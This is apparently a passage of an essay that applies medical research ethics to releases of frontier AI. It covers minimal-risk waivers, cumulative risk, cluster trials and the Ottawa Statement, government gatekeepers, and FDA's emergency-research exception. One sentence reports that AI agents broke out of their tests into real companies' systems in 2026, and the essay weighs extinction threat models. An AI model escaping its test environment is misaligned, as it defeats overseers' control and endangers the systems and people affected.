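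Small risks also add up. Five hundred releases at two micromorts each would bring each person's total risk of death to about 1 in 1,000, even if a board had correctly found each release no worse than a car trip. Medical research has a mild form of this problem. Two commenters on FDA's rule wanted the agency to track the cumulative effects on people who join several minimal-risk studies. FDA declined, partly because a central register of participants would threaten their privacy. That is a reasonable answer when few people join many studies. But a global risk would expose everyone repeatedly, so no register would be needed to identify who had been exposed.

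A regulator could address this by capping the total risk from all developers over a period and counting each release toward the cap. The minimal-risk rule has no such cap.

### "Rivals will release theirs anyway"

The defence of SUPPORT suggests another reply. The babies would have received oxygen whether or not they joined the trial, and people will face AI systems from other companies whether or not a developer releases its own. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, a review of guidelines, found that some guidelines express minimal risk as the additional risk of taking part. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, the developer's own release may add very little risk.

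Suppose five companies each have a system that would bring a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and that once one system is released, releasing the other four adds no further risk. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk, given that the others are releasing theirs. A board that accepted this argument from all five would approve every release, and everyone would face a 0.1% risk of death that they would not have faced if the board had refused them all.

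In the suicide-prevention trial, the patients' existing danger came from their illness, and no review board could remove it. The danger from rival AI systems comes from other companies that are making the same choice and could be subject to the same rule. A board with authority over all of these companies should therefore consider their releases together. For a board with authority over only one, the rivals' systems are part of the background risk, at least until someone persuades or compels the rivals to stop.

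Usual care also means more than common practice. OHRP's draft guidance was about treatments that medical experts accept as appropriate. A hospital could not defend a dangerous operation by pointing out that another hospital was about to perform it too. Experts have not accepted rival developers' AI systems in that sense, and many dispute that they are safe.

The argument also depends on an equivalent system being available elsewhere, which is not the case for a company with the most capable one. Releasing that system may also encourage others to hurry. The regulatory definition of minimal risk is about the probability and magnitude of harm, so a benefit to society cannot make a large risk minimal. This applies even if, as some defenders would add, holding back would lead to deaths because AI could speed up medicine.

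### "Nobody knows the probability"

A board can waive informed consent only if it finds that the risk is minimal, so it cannot grant a waiver when it cannot tell whether the risk is minimal. This holds even though a developer might also argue that a release cannot fail a numerical test if nobody knows how large its risk is.

Rid and her colleagues wanted committees to err on the side of caution when data are limited. They counted fewer than 100 observations as weak evidence, and expert opinion as weak by definition. By that standard, both Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% and LeCun's confidence that there is no threat are weak evidence.

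The threshold is so low that even people who doubt the danger may not be sure enough to call the risk minimal. A board might be 99% sure that a system cannot cause extinction, and put the chance of extinction at 5% if that judgment is wrong. The overall risk would then be 1% of 5%, or 500 micromorts, which is 250 times the risk of the car trip. To get down to two micromorts, the board would have to be 99.996% sure. LeCun may be right, but a board would need much stronger evidence than his reputation to be that sure.

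A record of safe releases provides only limited evidence that the next system's risk is minimal. If 100 similar systems have caused no catastrophe, a standard statistical rule puts the risk from the next one below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to two in a million would take about 1.5 million safe releases. The calculation also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, but developers build new models to do more than their predecessors.

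A good objection to this demand for certainty is that people can imagine a tiny chance of disaster from almost anything, so a board that insisted on disproving every such story would never approve even a questionnaire. A board should therefore first ask whether there is a credible way for the harm to happen. For AI there is at least some reason to think so, since many researchers take the danger seriously and AI agents broke out of their tests and into real companies' systems in 2026. Experts dispute whether a more capable system could go on from there to kill everyone.

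Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicists who reviewed its safety for CERN, which runs the collider, pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. Their argument did not depend on guessing a probability. AI developers have no comparable natural record to cite.

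### How imposed risks become ordinary

The daily-life standard can loosen over time because the risks people ordinarily encounter change. Hardly any child risked death in a car in 1890, but car travel is now part of daily life, so a researcher can defend a study as no more dangerous than a drive. If frontier AI came to carry a steady risk of catastrophe, people would encounter that risk every day, and developers could cite it as the ordinary level of risk when they released the next system.

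This could happen quickly. Suppose daily life carries a risk of two micromorts and a board lets a release add two more. The background risk is now four, so the next release may add four and bring it to eight. After nine releases the total is 1,024 micromorts, slightly more than 1 in 1,000, although no release added more risk than people already faced. A board that compared each release with a single everyday activity would slow this down, but only until AI became the riskiest of those activities.

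Some defenders of the daily-life standard say that research risks partly replace ordinary ones, since a child in a clinic is not out riding her bicycle. Binik answers that this argument fails when a risk outlasts the visit, as when the child cycles home with an experimental drug still in her body. The argument also fails for a catastrophic AI risk, because people would still drive and cycle while they faced it.

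Binik's own defence of the standard offers a way to stop the ratchet. She distinguishes acceptable risks from those that people merely accept, perhaps because they have misjudged them or cannot avoid them. On her view, the risks of daily life can justify research risks because they are part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and the lives a community wants to lead. Families could reduce their risk by never driving, but they would give up too much.

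Over a billion people choose to use ChatGPT, so a defender of AI could say that it is becoming part of such a trade. Their choice shows that they value the service, but it is little evidence that they would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of everyone's death for it. Societies do sometimes impose small risks on people for a wider benefit. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* gives the example of laws that require childhood vaccination. Legislatures passed those laws after scientists had measured the side effects, and can repeal them.

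Until a comparable public decision has made a risk from AI acceptable, a board could leave that risk out of the baseline and compare each new release with daily life without it. South Africa's council similarly refuses to count the dangers of war.

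## Who can agree on behalf of a group in a cluster trial?

If a developer tested an AI system on a whole town, residents who declined to take part would still live among people using it. Public health researchers have faced this problem for decades in cluster trials, which randomise whole villages or hospitals. They have often asked a village head or hospital director to agree for everybody, but it is unclear how far such an agreement can replace individual consent.

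### Why researchers randomise groups

Some treatments reach everyone in a place or nobody. A water company cannot chlorinate the supply for every second house on a street, and a radio campaign against smoking reaches whoever is listening. Other treatments could be given to individuals but would be hard to keep separate within a group. *Cluster-Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* (Kim, Schauer and Ciolino, 2025) gives the example of a teacher, who would struggle to use two teaching methods in the same classroom. In a trial of two ways to open the airway in cardiac arrest, researchers randomised ambulance services rather than patients because paramedics thought that looking up each patient's assignment would cause unacceptable delay.

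A trial that randomises groups needs more people than one that randomises individuals. People in the same village or hospital tend to resemble one another, so a second patient from one hospital adds less information than a patient from somewhere else. If each group contains *m* people and ρ is the correlation between members of a group, the trial needs about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many people. With 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, so a trial that would have needed 2,000 patients needs about 6,000.

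Whether anyone can refuse depends on who receives the treatment. Nobody can refuse chlorinated water without buying bottles or moving away, and an advertising campaign reaches even people who are driving through town. If researchers train doctors, the doctors can decline the course, but their patients may never hear of it. A third kind of trial randomises hospitals or wards but treats patients individually, so each patient could in principle say no. *Routine Versus Clinically Indicated Replacement of Peripheral Intravenous Catheters in Adults*, for example, reports a trial in Seoul that compared replacing catheters every 96 hours with replacing them only when there was a clinical reason. The review board waived written consent because the policy applied to whole wards, but any patient could decline the study procedures or ask for a new catheter.

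### The Ottawa Statement

The main ethical guidance on cluster trials is the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012), which came out of a five-year Canadian project and a 19-member panel that met in Ottawa in 2011. It makes 15 recommendations in seven areas: the reasons for randomising groups, ethics review, who counts as a participant, consent, gatekeepers, benefits and harms, and the protection of vulnerable people.

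They count someone as a participant if at least one of these is true:

- She is the intended recipient of a treatment in the trial, including the comparison treatment.
- The researchers directly target her surroundings.
- An investigator interacts with her to collect data about her.
- An investigator obtains private information that identifies her.

People who drink the treated water are therefore participants, even if they have never heard of the trial. When a trial has a doctor attend a course, her patients are usually not participants. Weijer and colleagues reason that the doctor must still act in her patients' best interests, so the trial does not endanger their welfare. That does not seem to follow if the course might teach her something false, although doctors also pick up bad advice outside trials.

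Participants must consent unless an ethics committee waives the requirement, which it may do on two conditions: the research is not feasible otherwise, and the treatments and data collection carry no more than minimal risk. If researchers worry that explaining the study will distort its results, the Statement recommends an alteration instead of a waiver, such as not telling people which group they are in. A committee can also waive consent for the water treatment and still require it for a blood test. Researchers may put up posters about the trial out of respect for people, but posters do not count as consent. (European Union law has its own simplified procedure for some cluster trials of drugs.)

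The recommendations on gatekeepers matter most for AI. Weijer and colleagues conclude that gatekeepers, such as mayors and head teachers, should not consent on behalf of the people in their group. When a daughter consents for a father with dementia, he cannot decide for himself and she knows what he values. A mayor does not know what most residents value, and most of them can decide for themselves. A gatekeeper may only permit researchers to enrol the group, and researchers should seek this permission when the trial may substantially affect the group's interests. A head teacher, for example, can consider whether the school has the staff and money for a trial, but her permission does not replace the consent of teachers or pupils.

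A gatekeeper needs legitimate authority, meaning that her position gives her the power to make this sort of decision and the members of the group recognise that power. Researchers can struggle to identify anyone with this authority outside organisations, as those interviewed for *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* did for municipalities and social groups.

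Gatekeepers also have their own interests. The FIRST trial tested looser limits on American surgical trainees' working hours. Kim and colleagues describe how the directors of the training programmes agreed to take part, but nobody asked the trainees. Because directors have night shifts to fill, they may not be the best judges of how long trainees should work.

Under these rules, a trial that carries more than minimal risk cannot go ahead if the researchers cannot ask the participants for consent, even if a gatekeeper agrees.

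### The loophole

In 2020 a philosopher and two of the Statement's authors warned that cluster designs could become a loophole in trials that randomise hospitals but treat patients individually. They meant that a researcher could escape an oversight requirement by her own decision, without substantially changing what she does to participants.

One of the critics' examples was a trial of antibiotics for people receiving a pacemaker. The researchers randomised hospitals instead of patients, each of whom they would have had to ask for consent. Each hospital adopted one antibiotic regimen as its standard for a time, and the researchers said that consent was impossible because the regimen was hospital policy. But the hospitals had adopted that policy to run the trial. The critics also pointed out that a hospital would make an exception for a patient who was allergic to the antibiotic, and asked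 why it could not make one for a patient who refused.

They found the same fault in two other arguments for waivers. Researchers say that asking patients for consent after randomisation biases the results, because patients can see which treatment they will get and may agree more readily if they like it. Researchers also say that cluster trials involve too many people to ask. Both difficulties are real, but researchers partly create them by choosing to randomise groups, which delays the request for consent and triples the number of patients.

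The critics proposed that a committee first ask whether it would waive consent if the researchers randomised individuals. If it would not, the researchers would need a compelling scientific reason for randomising groups, unrelated to avoiding consent. They would also have to show that the study would be invalid without a waiver and that the risk is minimal.

*Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) quotes two researchers who fear that requiring consent would make important low-risk studies impossible, especially large cluster trials that need almost everyone to take part. The fear is reasonable where both treatments are ordinary and patients would hardly care which they got. But saving money is no better a reason to waive consent in a cluster trial than in any other study.

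### How often researchers don't ask

Some evidence suggests that researchers use the loophole. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, by Zhang, Nicholls and colleagues, surveyed trials published between 2014 and 2019 that tested treatments under ordinary conditions of care. Of these trials, 85.0% obtained consent and 7.0% reported a waiver or no consent. When researchers gave reasons for not seeking consent, those reasons did not meet the minimum criteria in international guidance. Cluster trials obtained consent less often than other trials, as expected when a treatment such as a media campaign reaches a whole group at once. But the gap remained among cluster trials with no treatment aimed at a whole group or at professionals. Some of those researchers may have had good reasons, and a survey of published papers cannot show their motives.

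Waivers seem more common in stepped-wedge trials, in which every group starts without the treatment and researchers randomise when each group gets it. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, reviewed 160 of them. Of the 135 that reported on patients' consent, 55 (41%) had not obtained it, and 13 of those gave no reason.

A stated reason for not seeking consent may also be incomplete. *Classroom effects of a preventive behavioral management program* reports that consent was not required for a Swedish trial of a programme for managing classroom behaviour because the study collected no personal or sensitive information. That reason addresses privacy, but under the Ottawa criteria, pupils whose classroom the researchers set out to change are participants even if nobody records their names. A committee would therefore still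 have to consider the risk to them and whether asking for consent was feasible.

Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues went through 53 publications that engaged with the Ottawa Statement and found 24 gaps in it. Several bear on AI:

- When may a gatekeeper refuse? A hospital administrator might block a study because it could expose poor care.
- When does a cluster trial need a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping?
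- What protection do bystanders deserve?
- Must a committee review a government programme, or only the researchers' study of it?

Researchers disagree about how much of a government programme a committee should review. One group says that a government would carry out its programme anyway, so the committee should review only what the researchers themselves do, such as collecting data. Charles Weijer and Monica Taljaard, who both worked on the Statement, reply that a government is not carrying out its programme as usual once researchers have helped it to randomise provinces. An AI developer could use the first argument about a release it had already planned. The reply would then apply to whatever the developer changed in order to learn, such as which countries got the system first.

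Weijer, Taljaard and others are now updating the Statement. In January 2026, the review of stepped-wedge trials still called the new version forthcoming. It needs a wider range of authors. *Ethical issues in cluster randomized trials conducted in low- and middle-income countries* notes that the original authors acknowledged having too few voices from poorer countries, although many cluster trials take place there.

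### Mosquitoes in Yogyakarta

In a trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, researchers combined several kinds of agreement. The *Aedes aegypti* mosquito spreads dengue, a viral disease that puts many people in hospital, but it is much worse at passing on the virus when it carries a bacterium called *Wolbachia*. The bacterium spreads by itself because when wild mosquitoes mate with carriers, only offspring that carry the bacterium survive.

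*Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue* (Utarini, Indriani and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in an area with about 311,700 residents. The researchers divided the area into 24 clusters and released infected mosquitoes in 12 of them during 2017. Over the next two years, 18 clinics enrolled patients with fever and tested their blood. The tests found dengue in 67 of 2,905 patients from the treated areas (2.3%) and 318 of 3,401 from the untreated areas (9.4%). The researchers estimated that the mosquitoes prevented 77% of dengue cases and 86% of hospital admissions for dengue.

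The researchers first sought agreement from community leaders. The trial's protocol, *The AWED trial (Applying Wolbachia to Eliminate Dengue)* (Anders, Indriani and colleagues, 2018), describes a long public campaign, after which the leaders of all 37 administrative areas agreed in writing to accept the mosquitoes if randomly assigned to receive them. The researchers invited the leaders to a public event where a coin toss decided which half of the clusters would be treated. At the clinics, each patient or parent gave written consent before the blood test.

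However, nobody asked each resident about the mosquitoes. Utarini and colleagues think most people in the treated areas did not know which group they were in, because the containers were placed discreetly in a minority of properties.

Researchers elsewhere have done more to ask individuals. Those in Cairns, Australia, spent two years talking to residents and sought consent from one member of each household that agreed, according to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*. *Environmental factors influence the local establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* reports that researchers in a Vietnamese community asked a sample of 370 households whether they consented to the release, and all of them did. The local authority then gave final approval. Unanimity in a sample is good evidence that few people minded, but the sampled households could not consent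 for the others.

It is unclear whether the residents of Yogyakarta were participants. Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, discussing a similar trial, classify people as bystanders if released mosquitoes affect them only incidentally, because such people are neither the intended recipients nor the direct targets of the intervention. This is a strange description of people whom the researchers hoped to protect from dengue. If the residents were participants, the trial needed a waiver for the releases, and the case for one would depend mainly on the risk. *Reduced dengue incidence following deployments of Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia*, which reports earlier releases, describes a risk assessment commissioned by the Indonesian research ministry as independent and says that it found a negligible risk of harm over the next 30 years. The 37 signatures would not have been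 enough without a finding like this.

The trial was also hard to leave. A resident who refused to have a container in her garden was still exposed to mosquitoes from next door, and *Wolbachia* stays in a mosquito population for years without further releases. By the second year it had spread into the edges of some untreated areas.

### The school-closure trial

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a research ethics committee rejected a proposed cluster trial of school closures in Norway because it would violate the requirement for individual consent. The trial's supporters thought it was necessary for good policy. LeBlanc, Williamson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Individual consent in cluster randomised trials for non-pharmaceutical interventions* that Norway's strict law makes cluster trials of public health measures practically impossible.

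It can look perverse that a government may close every school in the country without asking parents, but can't do the same to a random selection of schools to find out whether closing them helps. Michelle Meyer's criticism of people who accept an untested policy but object to testing it seems to apply here.

LeBlanc and colleagues nevertheless think the committee was right to reject this trial, because it would not have settled the question. The effect of closing a school on an airborne infection is very hard to measure, presumably in part because children from closed schools still meet children from open ones, so the two groups infect each other. Policymakers also had other kinds of evidence. LeBlanc and colleagues would add a condition to the Ottawa Statement that a trial that overrides people's right to consent must be highly likely to close a gap in knowledge.

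The aim of the condition seems right. If people lose the chance to refuse because the knowledge is important, the study should at least be capable of producing it. The Yogyakarta researchers could make that case, since they had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of dengue and had a reliable blood test for the disease. But a committee that took "highly likely" literally might approve almost nothing, because researchers run trials when they don't know what will happen, and even a well-designed trial can end inconclusively.

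### Could a government agree for its people?

AI releases share features with all of these trials. A person can stop using a chatbot, as a patient can refuse a drug. A bank that gives its staff an AI assistant is more like a hospital that sends its doctors on a course, and the bank's customers may never find out that the staff use it. The dangers that Roman Yampolskiy and others fear would reach everyone, as a change to a town's water supply reaches all its residents.

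The warning about loopholes applies directly to the chatbot. A developer could let people keep the old model for a while. If it instead chooses to move all its users to a new model on the same day, it might say that it could not exclude those who objected, even though its own choice caused the problem.

A government is the most plausible gatekeeper for dangers that nobody can avoid. Taljaard, Weijer and colleagues (2013) mention a municipal council as a possible gatekeeper in their shorter guide to the Statement, *Ottawa Statement on the ethical design and conduct of cluster randomised trials*. They also suggest that others could extend the recommendations beyond health research. An elected parliament has the position and the recognition that a gatekeeper needs under the Statement, at least among its own citizens.

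The European Union comes closest to having a gatekeeper for AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, ask the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a provider that does not comply. The head of a village or a school can similarly pull the group out of a trial. But a researcher needs the gatekeeper's permission before starting a trial, whereas the AI Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. So if the Commission has not objected to a model, it may simply not have finished reviewing it.

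The American arrangement gives the government less power. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, with no legal penalty for companies that ignore it. The auditors may well do some good, but the government cannot use the accord to refuse a release, so its signature is weak evidence that it has agreed to any particular release. The companies' promises are more like those of researchers who promise to supervise themselves more carefully.

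A government could go further and license each release, but its permission would decide only whether the country took part. Under the Ottawa rules, participants would still have to consent unless a committee waived the requirement. A committee could do that only if the risk was minimal, and the government's approval would not reduce the risk.

Parliaments expose citizens to serious risks without asking each of them, for example when they build nuclear power stations or go to war. Defenders of AI can cite this precedent, and it may justify a release. But the justification would then come from political authority, checked by elections and courts, rather than from the rules for cluster trials. Governments also want economic growth and military advantage from AI, so they have a larger stake in the decision than a head teacher usually does.

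### People abroad, and nobody left out

A government's authority mostly ends at its border. In Yogyakarta, the researchers had the agreement of the leaders of every area that might receive mosquitoes. The equivalent for an AI system that could cause a global catastrophe would be the agreement of nearly 200 governments. If Kenya's parliament voted against releasing such a system and the United States allowed it, Kenyans would face the same risk of extinction as Americans. Some governments would fail the Statement's second test even at home, because they rule people who do not recognise their authority.

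If every government had to agree, any one of them could veto a technology that might save lives elsewhere. Countries do not usually give each other that power. They build power stations and airports that put foreigners at some risk, and mostly argue about compensation and safety standards. That seems tolerable for small or local risks, but it is much harder to accept for a risk of killing everyone. Even a treaty among the main AI powers would leave most countries without a say.

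A worldwide release also lacks a comparison group. Without untreated clusters, the Yogyakarta researchers could not have known whether the mosquitoes or a dry year had reduced dengue. National differences sometimes provide a comparison for AI. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority, and economists compared the output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Many Italians looked for ways around the block, which made the comparison less clear, much as the wandering mosquitoes did in Yogyakarta.

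A developer could do something similar by releasing a system to one country at a time, in random order, as in a stepped-wedge trial. It might learn a good deal about the system's effects on jobs, schools or elections, and a country later in the order could withdraw if things went badly for the first few.

This would not work for extinction, because people in the countries still waiting would die too. A release to everyone at once would therefore do badly on LeBlanc's condition for most of the questions that might justify it. Some questions are exceptions because they need no comparison group. A developer that wants to know whether its system will ever break into a hospital's computers only has to see it happen once, but it can look for that in a simulation.

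Leaving is also difficult, and how difficult depends on the kind of release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall every copy. In this respect, publishing the weights is like releasing *Wolbachia*. The researchers in Indonesia had tried small releases in four communities before the trial and could point to an official finding of negligible risk, but no comparable finding exists for the most capable AI systems.

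### An AI trial in Nairobi clinics

Researchers can test AI in ways that a gatekeeper has the authority to permit. In July 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

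Penda had clear authority to allow the tool in its own clinics, and it could turn the tool off. The study also had a comparison group. Clinicians could ignore the tool's warnings, so a bad suggestion could affect a patient only if a trained person accepted it.

Even with Penda's permission, each research participant should either consent or be covered by a committee's waiver. Under the Ottawa criteria, the clinicians were participants because they received the tool. Patients would be participants too if the researchers contacted them for data or used records that identified them. A waiver is easier to defend here than for a worldwide release, because the tool gave advice to clinicians who still made the decisions. The clinicians may have needed more protection than the patients in one respect, because the study measured their mistakes and Penda was their employer. Under the Ottawa Statement,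 committees should pay special attention to consent from people in that position, who may find it hard to say no.

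## When may emergency research proceed without consent?

When a patient's heart has stopped, or a car crash has left them bleeding heavily, paramedics have only minutes to act and cannot ask the patient to consent to research. If researchers never study such patients, doctors will keep using treatments that may not work. But a trial of a new emergency drug nearly always carries more than minimal risk, so the ordinary waiver of consent doesn't cover it.

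In 1996 the FDA adopted an exception for emergency research, 21 CFR 50.24. It is the main US rule allowing research without consent when the risk is more than minimal, so it is the obvious one to consider for a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

### Why FDA made an exception

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent, but before 1996 researchers had great difficulty lawfully comparing two such treatments. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), which explains the new rule, includes a comment that this kind of research had been at a halt since mid-1993.

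FDA's later guidance, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), adds that ethical concerns about studying people who cannot consent had left much of standard emergency care without a proper trial. When researchers tested some standard treatments, they found them ineffective or harmful. Doctors had given steroids to people with serious head injuries for decades before a trial of about 10,000 patients, published in 2004, found that the drugs increased deaths. Unconscious patients were already receiving treatments of unknown value without their consent, and nobody was learning much from it.

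About 90 people and organisations commented on the FDA's proposal. Most supported it, including the American Heart Association and the Brain Injury Association. The 16 opposing comments came mainly from individuals who objected to any waiver of informed consent.

### What the board must find

The current text of eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* requires a review board to make and record seven findings before researchers can, for example, test a drug without consent on people whose hearts have stopped. A licensed physician who advises or sits on the board, and has no part in the trial, must agree with the findings.

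The board must first find that the patients' lives are in danger, that the available treatments are "unproven or unsatisfactory", and that a trial is necessary to find out whether the drug is safe and effective. Otherwise, researchers could withhold a good treatment from patients to test a doubtful one. FDA counts standard care as unproven if it has never been rigorously tested. A treatment that works may still be unsatisfactory because it saves too few people, acts too slowly, has serious side effects, or is hard to use where the emergency happens. These definitions are broad and would cover most emergency treatments.

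Next, the board must find that consent is not feasible, for three reasons that must all hold:

- The patients' condition prevents them from consenting.
- Researchers must give the treatment before they could get consent from a legally authorised representative, usually a close relative.
- They have no reasonable way of knowing in advance who will need it.

Each reason rules out a different person to ask for consent, or a different time to ask. For instance, if everyone at risk were about to have the same heart operation, researchers could ask them the day before.

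The third finding is that taking part offers patients a prospect of direct benefit. Animal studies and other evidence must support this, and the risks must be reasonable given how dangerous the patients' condition is and what standard treatment can do. This requirement prevents researchers from using incapacitated patients purely as a source of knowledge. FDA therefore expects researchers to do the earliest drug studies, which mostly measure how the body handles a new compound, in volunteers who can consent. A trial may use a placebo, but in nearly all cases all participants must also get standard care.

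There is no fixed limit on risk. A board might accept a drug that kills one patient in fifty if the condition it treats kills most people who have it, but would not accept that drug for a headache.

The fourth finding is that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. If the results from stroke patients who are awake would also hold for those in a coma, FDA expects researchers to study the patients who can consent. Even when researchers could ask for consent in advance, they might have to ask too many people. If one in 100 heart patients in a hospital will have a particular arrhythmia, researchers who need 500 cases would have to get consent from 50,000 people.

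Fifth, the researchers must define the "therapeutic window", the period after the emergency begins in which the treatment can still work, and base it on scientific evidence. During that window they must try to reach each patient's representative and, if feasible, ask for consent before going ahead. They must report these efforts to the board. If a drug works for four hours after an injury, the researchers must use that time to seek consent, but a device that restarts the heart may leave them almost no time.

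The sixth finding is that the researchers have a proper consent form and procedure ready, along with a way for family members to object, because a relative is sometimes with the patient.

The last finding covers added protections. The researchers must consult the communities patients will come from, announce the trial and its risks publicly beforehand, and publish the results afterwards. An independent data monitoring committee must oversee the trial. If no legal representative is available, the researchers must try to give another family member the chance to object within the window. These measures are meant to restore some of the scrutiny and openness lost when nobody can ask the patient.

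Researchers must tell survivors, or their relatives, about the trial as soon as feasible. Survivors or relatives may then end participation without penalty, but they cannot withdraw the data already collected, because FDA wants to judge a product on everything that happened to the people who received it.

In addition to board approval, the sponsor needs separate written authorisation from FDA for the trial, even if it already has permission to study the same drug in other patients. If a board refuses the trial, the sponsor must promptly send the board's reasons to FDA and to the other investigators and boards involved, so that it cannot seek another board's approval without disclosing the refusal.

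Nobody can waive the conditions, so a trial that fails any one of them does not qualify for the exception, however urgent or valuable it is. An earlier version of FDA's guidance mentioned applying to the agency for a waiver, in its answer about foreign trial sites. FDA deleted the phrase in 2013 to make clear that the rule has no such provision.

Some US federal departments have even stricter rules. UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* says that the Department of Veterans Affairs does not allow planned emergency research without consent, and that the Defense Department allows it only with the Secretary of Defense's permission. The health department has a nearly identical waiver for emergency research that FDA does not regulate, but that waiver excludes pregnant women and prisoners.

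### Seizures in the ambulance

Status epilepticus is a prolonged seizure that can cause brain damage or death. Lorazepam injected into a vein can stop it, but paramedics may struggle to get a needle into a convulsing patient's vein. Silbergleit, Durkalski and colleagues (2012), in *Intramuscular versus Intravenous Therapy for Prehospital Status Epilepticus*, tested whether midazolam injected into a muscle would work as well.

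In this trial, RAMPART, every patient got both a muscle injection and an infusion into a vein. One contained the active drug and the other a placebo, and the paramedics did not know which. More than 4,000 paramedics from 33 ambulance services took part. On arrival at hospital, 73% of patients in the midazolam group had stopped convulsing without further drugs, compared with 63% in the lorazepam group.

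Midazolam injected into muscle did better than intravenous lorazepam because it was quicker to give. UMEM's *IM Midazolam vs IV Lorazepam for Seizure Pre-Hospital* (2012) reports that, among patients whose seizures stopped before they reached hospital, the midazolam group typically received the active drug after 1.2 minutes and the lorazepam group after 4.8. Midazolam then took about 1.7 minutes longer to work, which was less than the 3.6 minutes saved in giving it.

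The trial fits the rule well. A convulsing patient cannot consent, and a few minutes' delay matters. Everyone received an active drug, and paramedics had already been using the muscle route increasingly often. The investigators consulted local residents beforehand, according to UCSF (2012). FDA had not approved midazolam for this use, so they ran the trial under an FDA application, as *The Midazolam RAMPART Study Medical Records Project* notes. The condition about existing treatment is the least obvious fit, since lorazepam worked. RAMPART satisfies it only because an effective drug can still be unsatisfactory if it is slow or difficult to give in an ambulance.

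*Randomized Trial of Three Anticonvulsant Medications for Status Epilepticus* (Kapur, Elm and colleagues, 2019) later compared levetiracetam, fosphenytoin and valproate, which doctors commonly use when seizures continue after drugs of this type. Clinical guidelines did not specify which of the three to choose. The trial enrolled 384 patients at 57 hospital emergency departments, according to The Hospitalist. It ended early because the data already showed that the drugs were equally safe and effective, according to NIH's *Drugs equally effective for severe seizure disorder*. More patients died in the levetiracetam group, but JournalFeed's *Status Epilepticus* notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

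The investigators had also designed the trial to adapt as results came in. Cock, Coles and colleagues argue in *Lessons from the Established Status Epilepticus Treatment Trial* that this can make a trial safer and more efficient, which matters more when patients have not consented. No drug proved better than the others. The patients probably lost little by taking part, since a doctor outside the trial would have had to choose among the same drugs without good evidence.

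### PolyHeme

PolyHeme was a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from the haemoglobin in expired donated blood. It carried oxygen and could be stored for over a year and given to patients of any blood type. Ambulances did not carry blood, so paramedics could give bleeding patients only saline, which replaces lost fluid but cannot carry oxygen. A substitute might therefore have saved many lives.

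The company's main trial, which FDA approved in 2003, enrolled injured patients with dangerously low blood pressure. *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2009) describes the design. One group received saline in the ambulance and blood at the hospital. The other received PolyHeme in the ambulance and then in the hospital instead of blood, up to six units in the first 12 hours after the injury. Hospital staff tried to get consent for the hospital phase, but if they could not reach anyone, the patient stayed in the trial.

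In March 2006, Senator Grassley, chair of the US Senate Finance Committee, sent FDA an open letter by the bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson (Grassley 2006). They supported emergency research without consent and had no objection to the ambulance phase of the study. But they argued that the exception no longer applied once a patient reached a hospital, because blood was available there. A patient could die in the hospital while doctors withheld blood, the standard treatment, for a study that nobody had agreed to.

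The bioethicists thought the trial's defenders were using "unsatisfactory" in two senses. Saline is unsatisfactory because it cannot correct the shock from blood loss, and patients die for lack of a better treatment. Blood is unsatisfactory only because it has side effects, as all treatments do. If side effects were enough, researchers could use the exception for almost any emergency.

They also suspected the 12 hours had little to do with the patients in the trial. City ambulances usually reach a hospital within an hour, but a wounded soldier may wait much longer. If the purpose was to imitate a battlefield, civilians were bearing a risk for soldiers' benefit. The bioethicists wanted the company to separate the two phases and give patients blood in hospital unless they or their representatives had consented to PolyHeme.

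According to Medical Device Daily, Northfield replied that blood "may not be the optimal treatment for the early care of trauma". Transfused patients more often suffer organ failure, and the company hoped that avoiding early transfusion would save lives. The bioethicists accepted that nobody knew which treatment was better. They thought this uncertainty was a good reason for a trial with consent, but that it did not make blood an unsatisfactory treatment.

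The rule requires both that consent is not feasible and that existing treatment is unproven or unsatisfactory. Mark Cichon, an investigator at Loyola University Medical Center, told American Medical News (2004) that an injured patient's mental state might make consent impossible even where blood was available. He was surely right about many patients, but his point addresses only the first requirement.

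The company also pointed out that FDA and 32 review boards had accepted the protocol, and that the data monitoring committee had recommended no changes after looking at the first 500 patients. Staff tried to contact relatives every 20 minutes for the first two hours. This is decent evidence that the company was not evading its regulator, but weaker evidence that the regulator had read the rule correctly, because some boards had refused the trial and the Office for Human Research Protections had written to FDA about "urgent ethical concerns".

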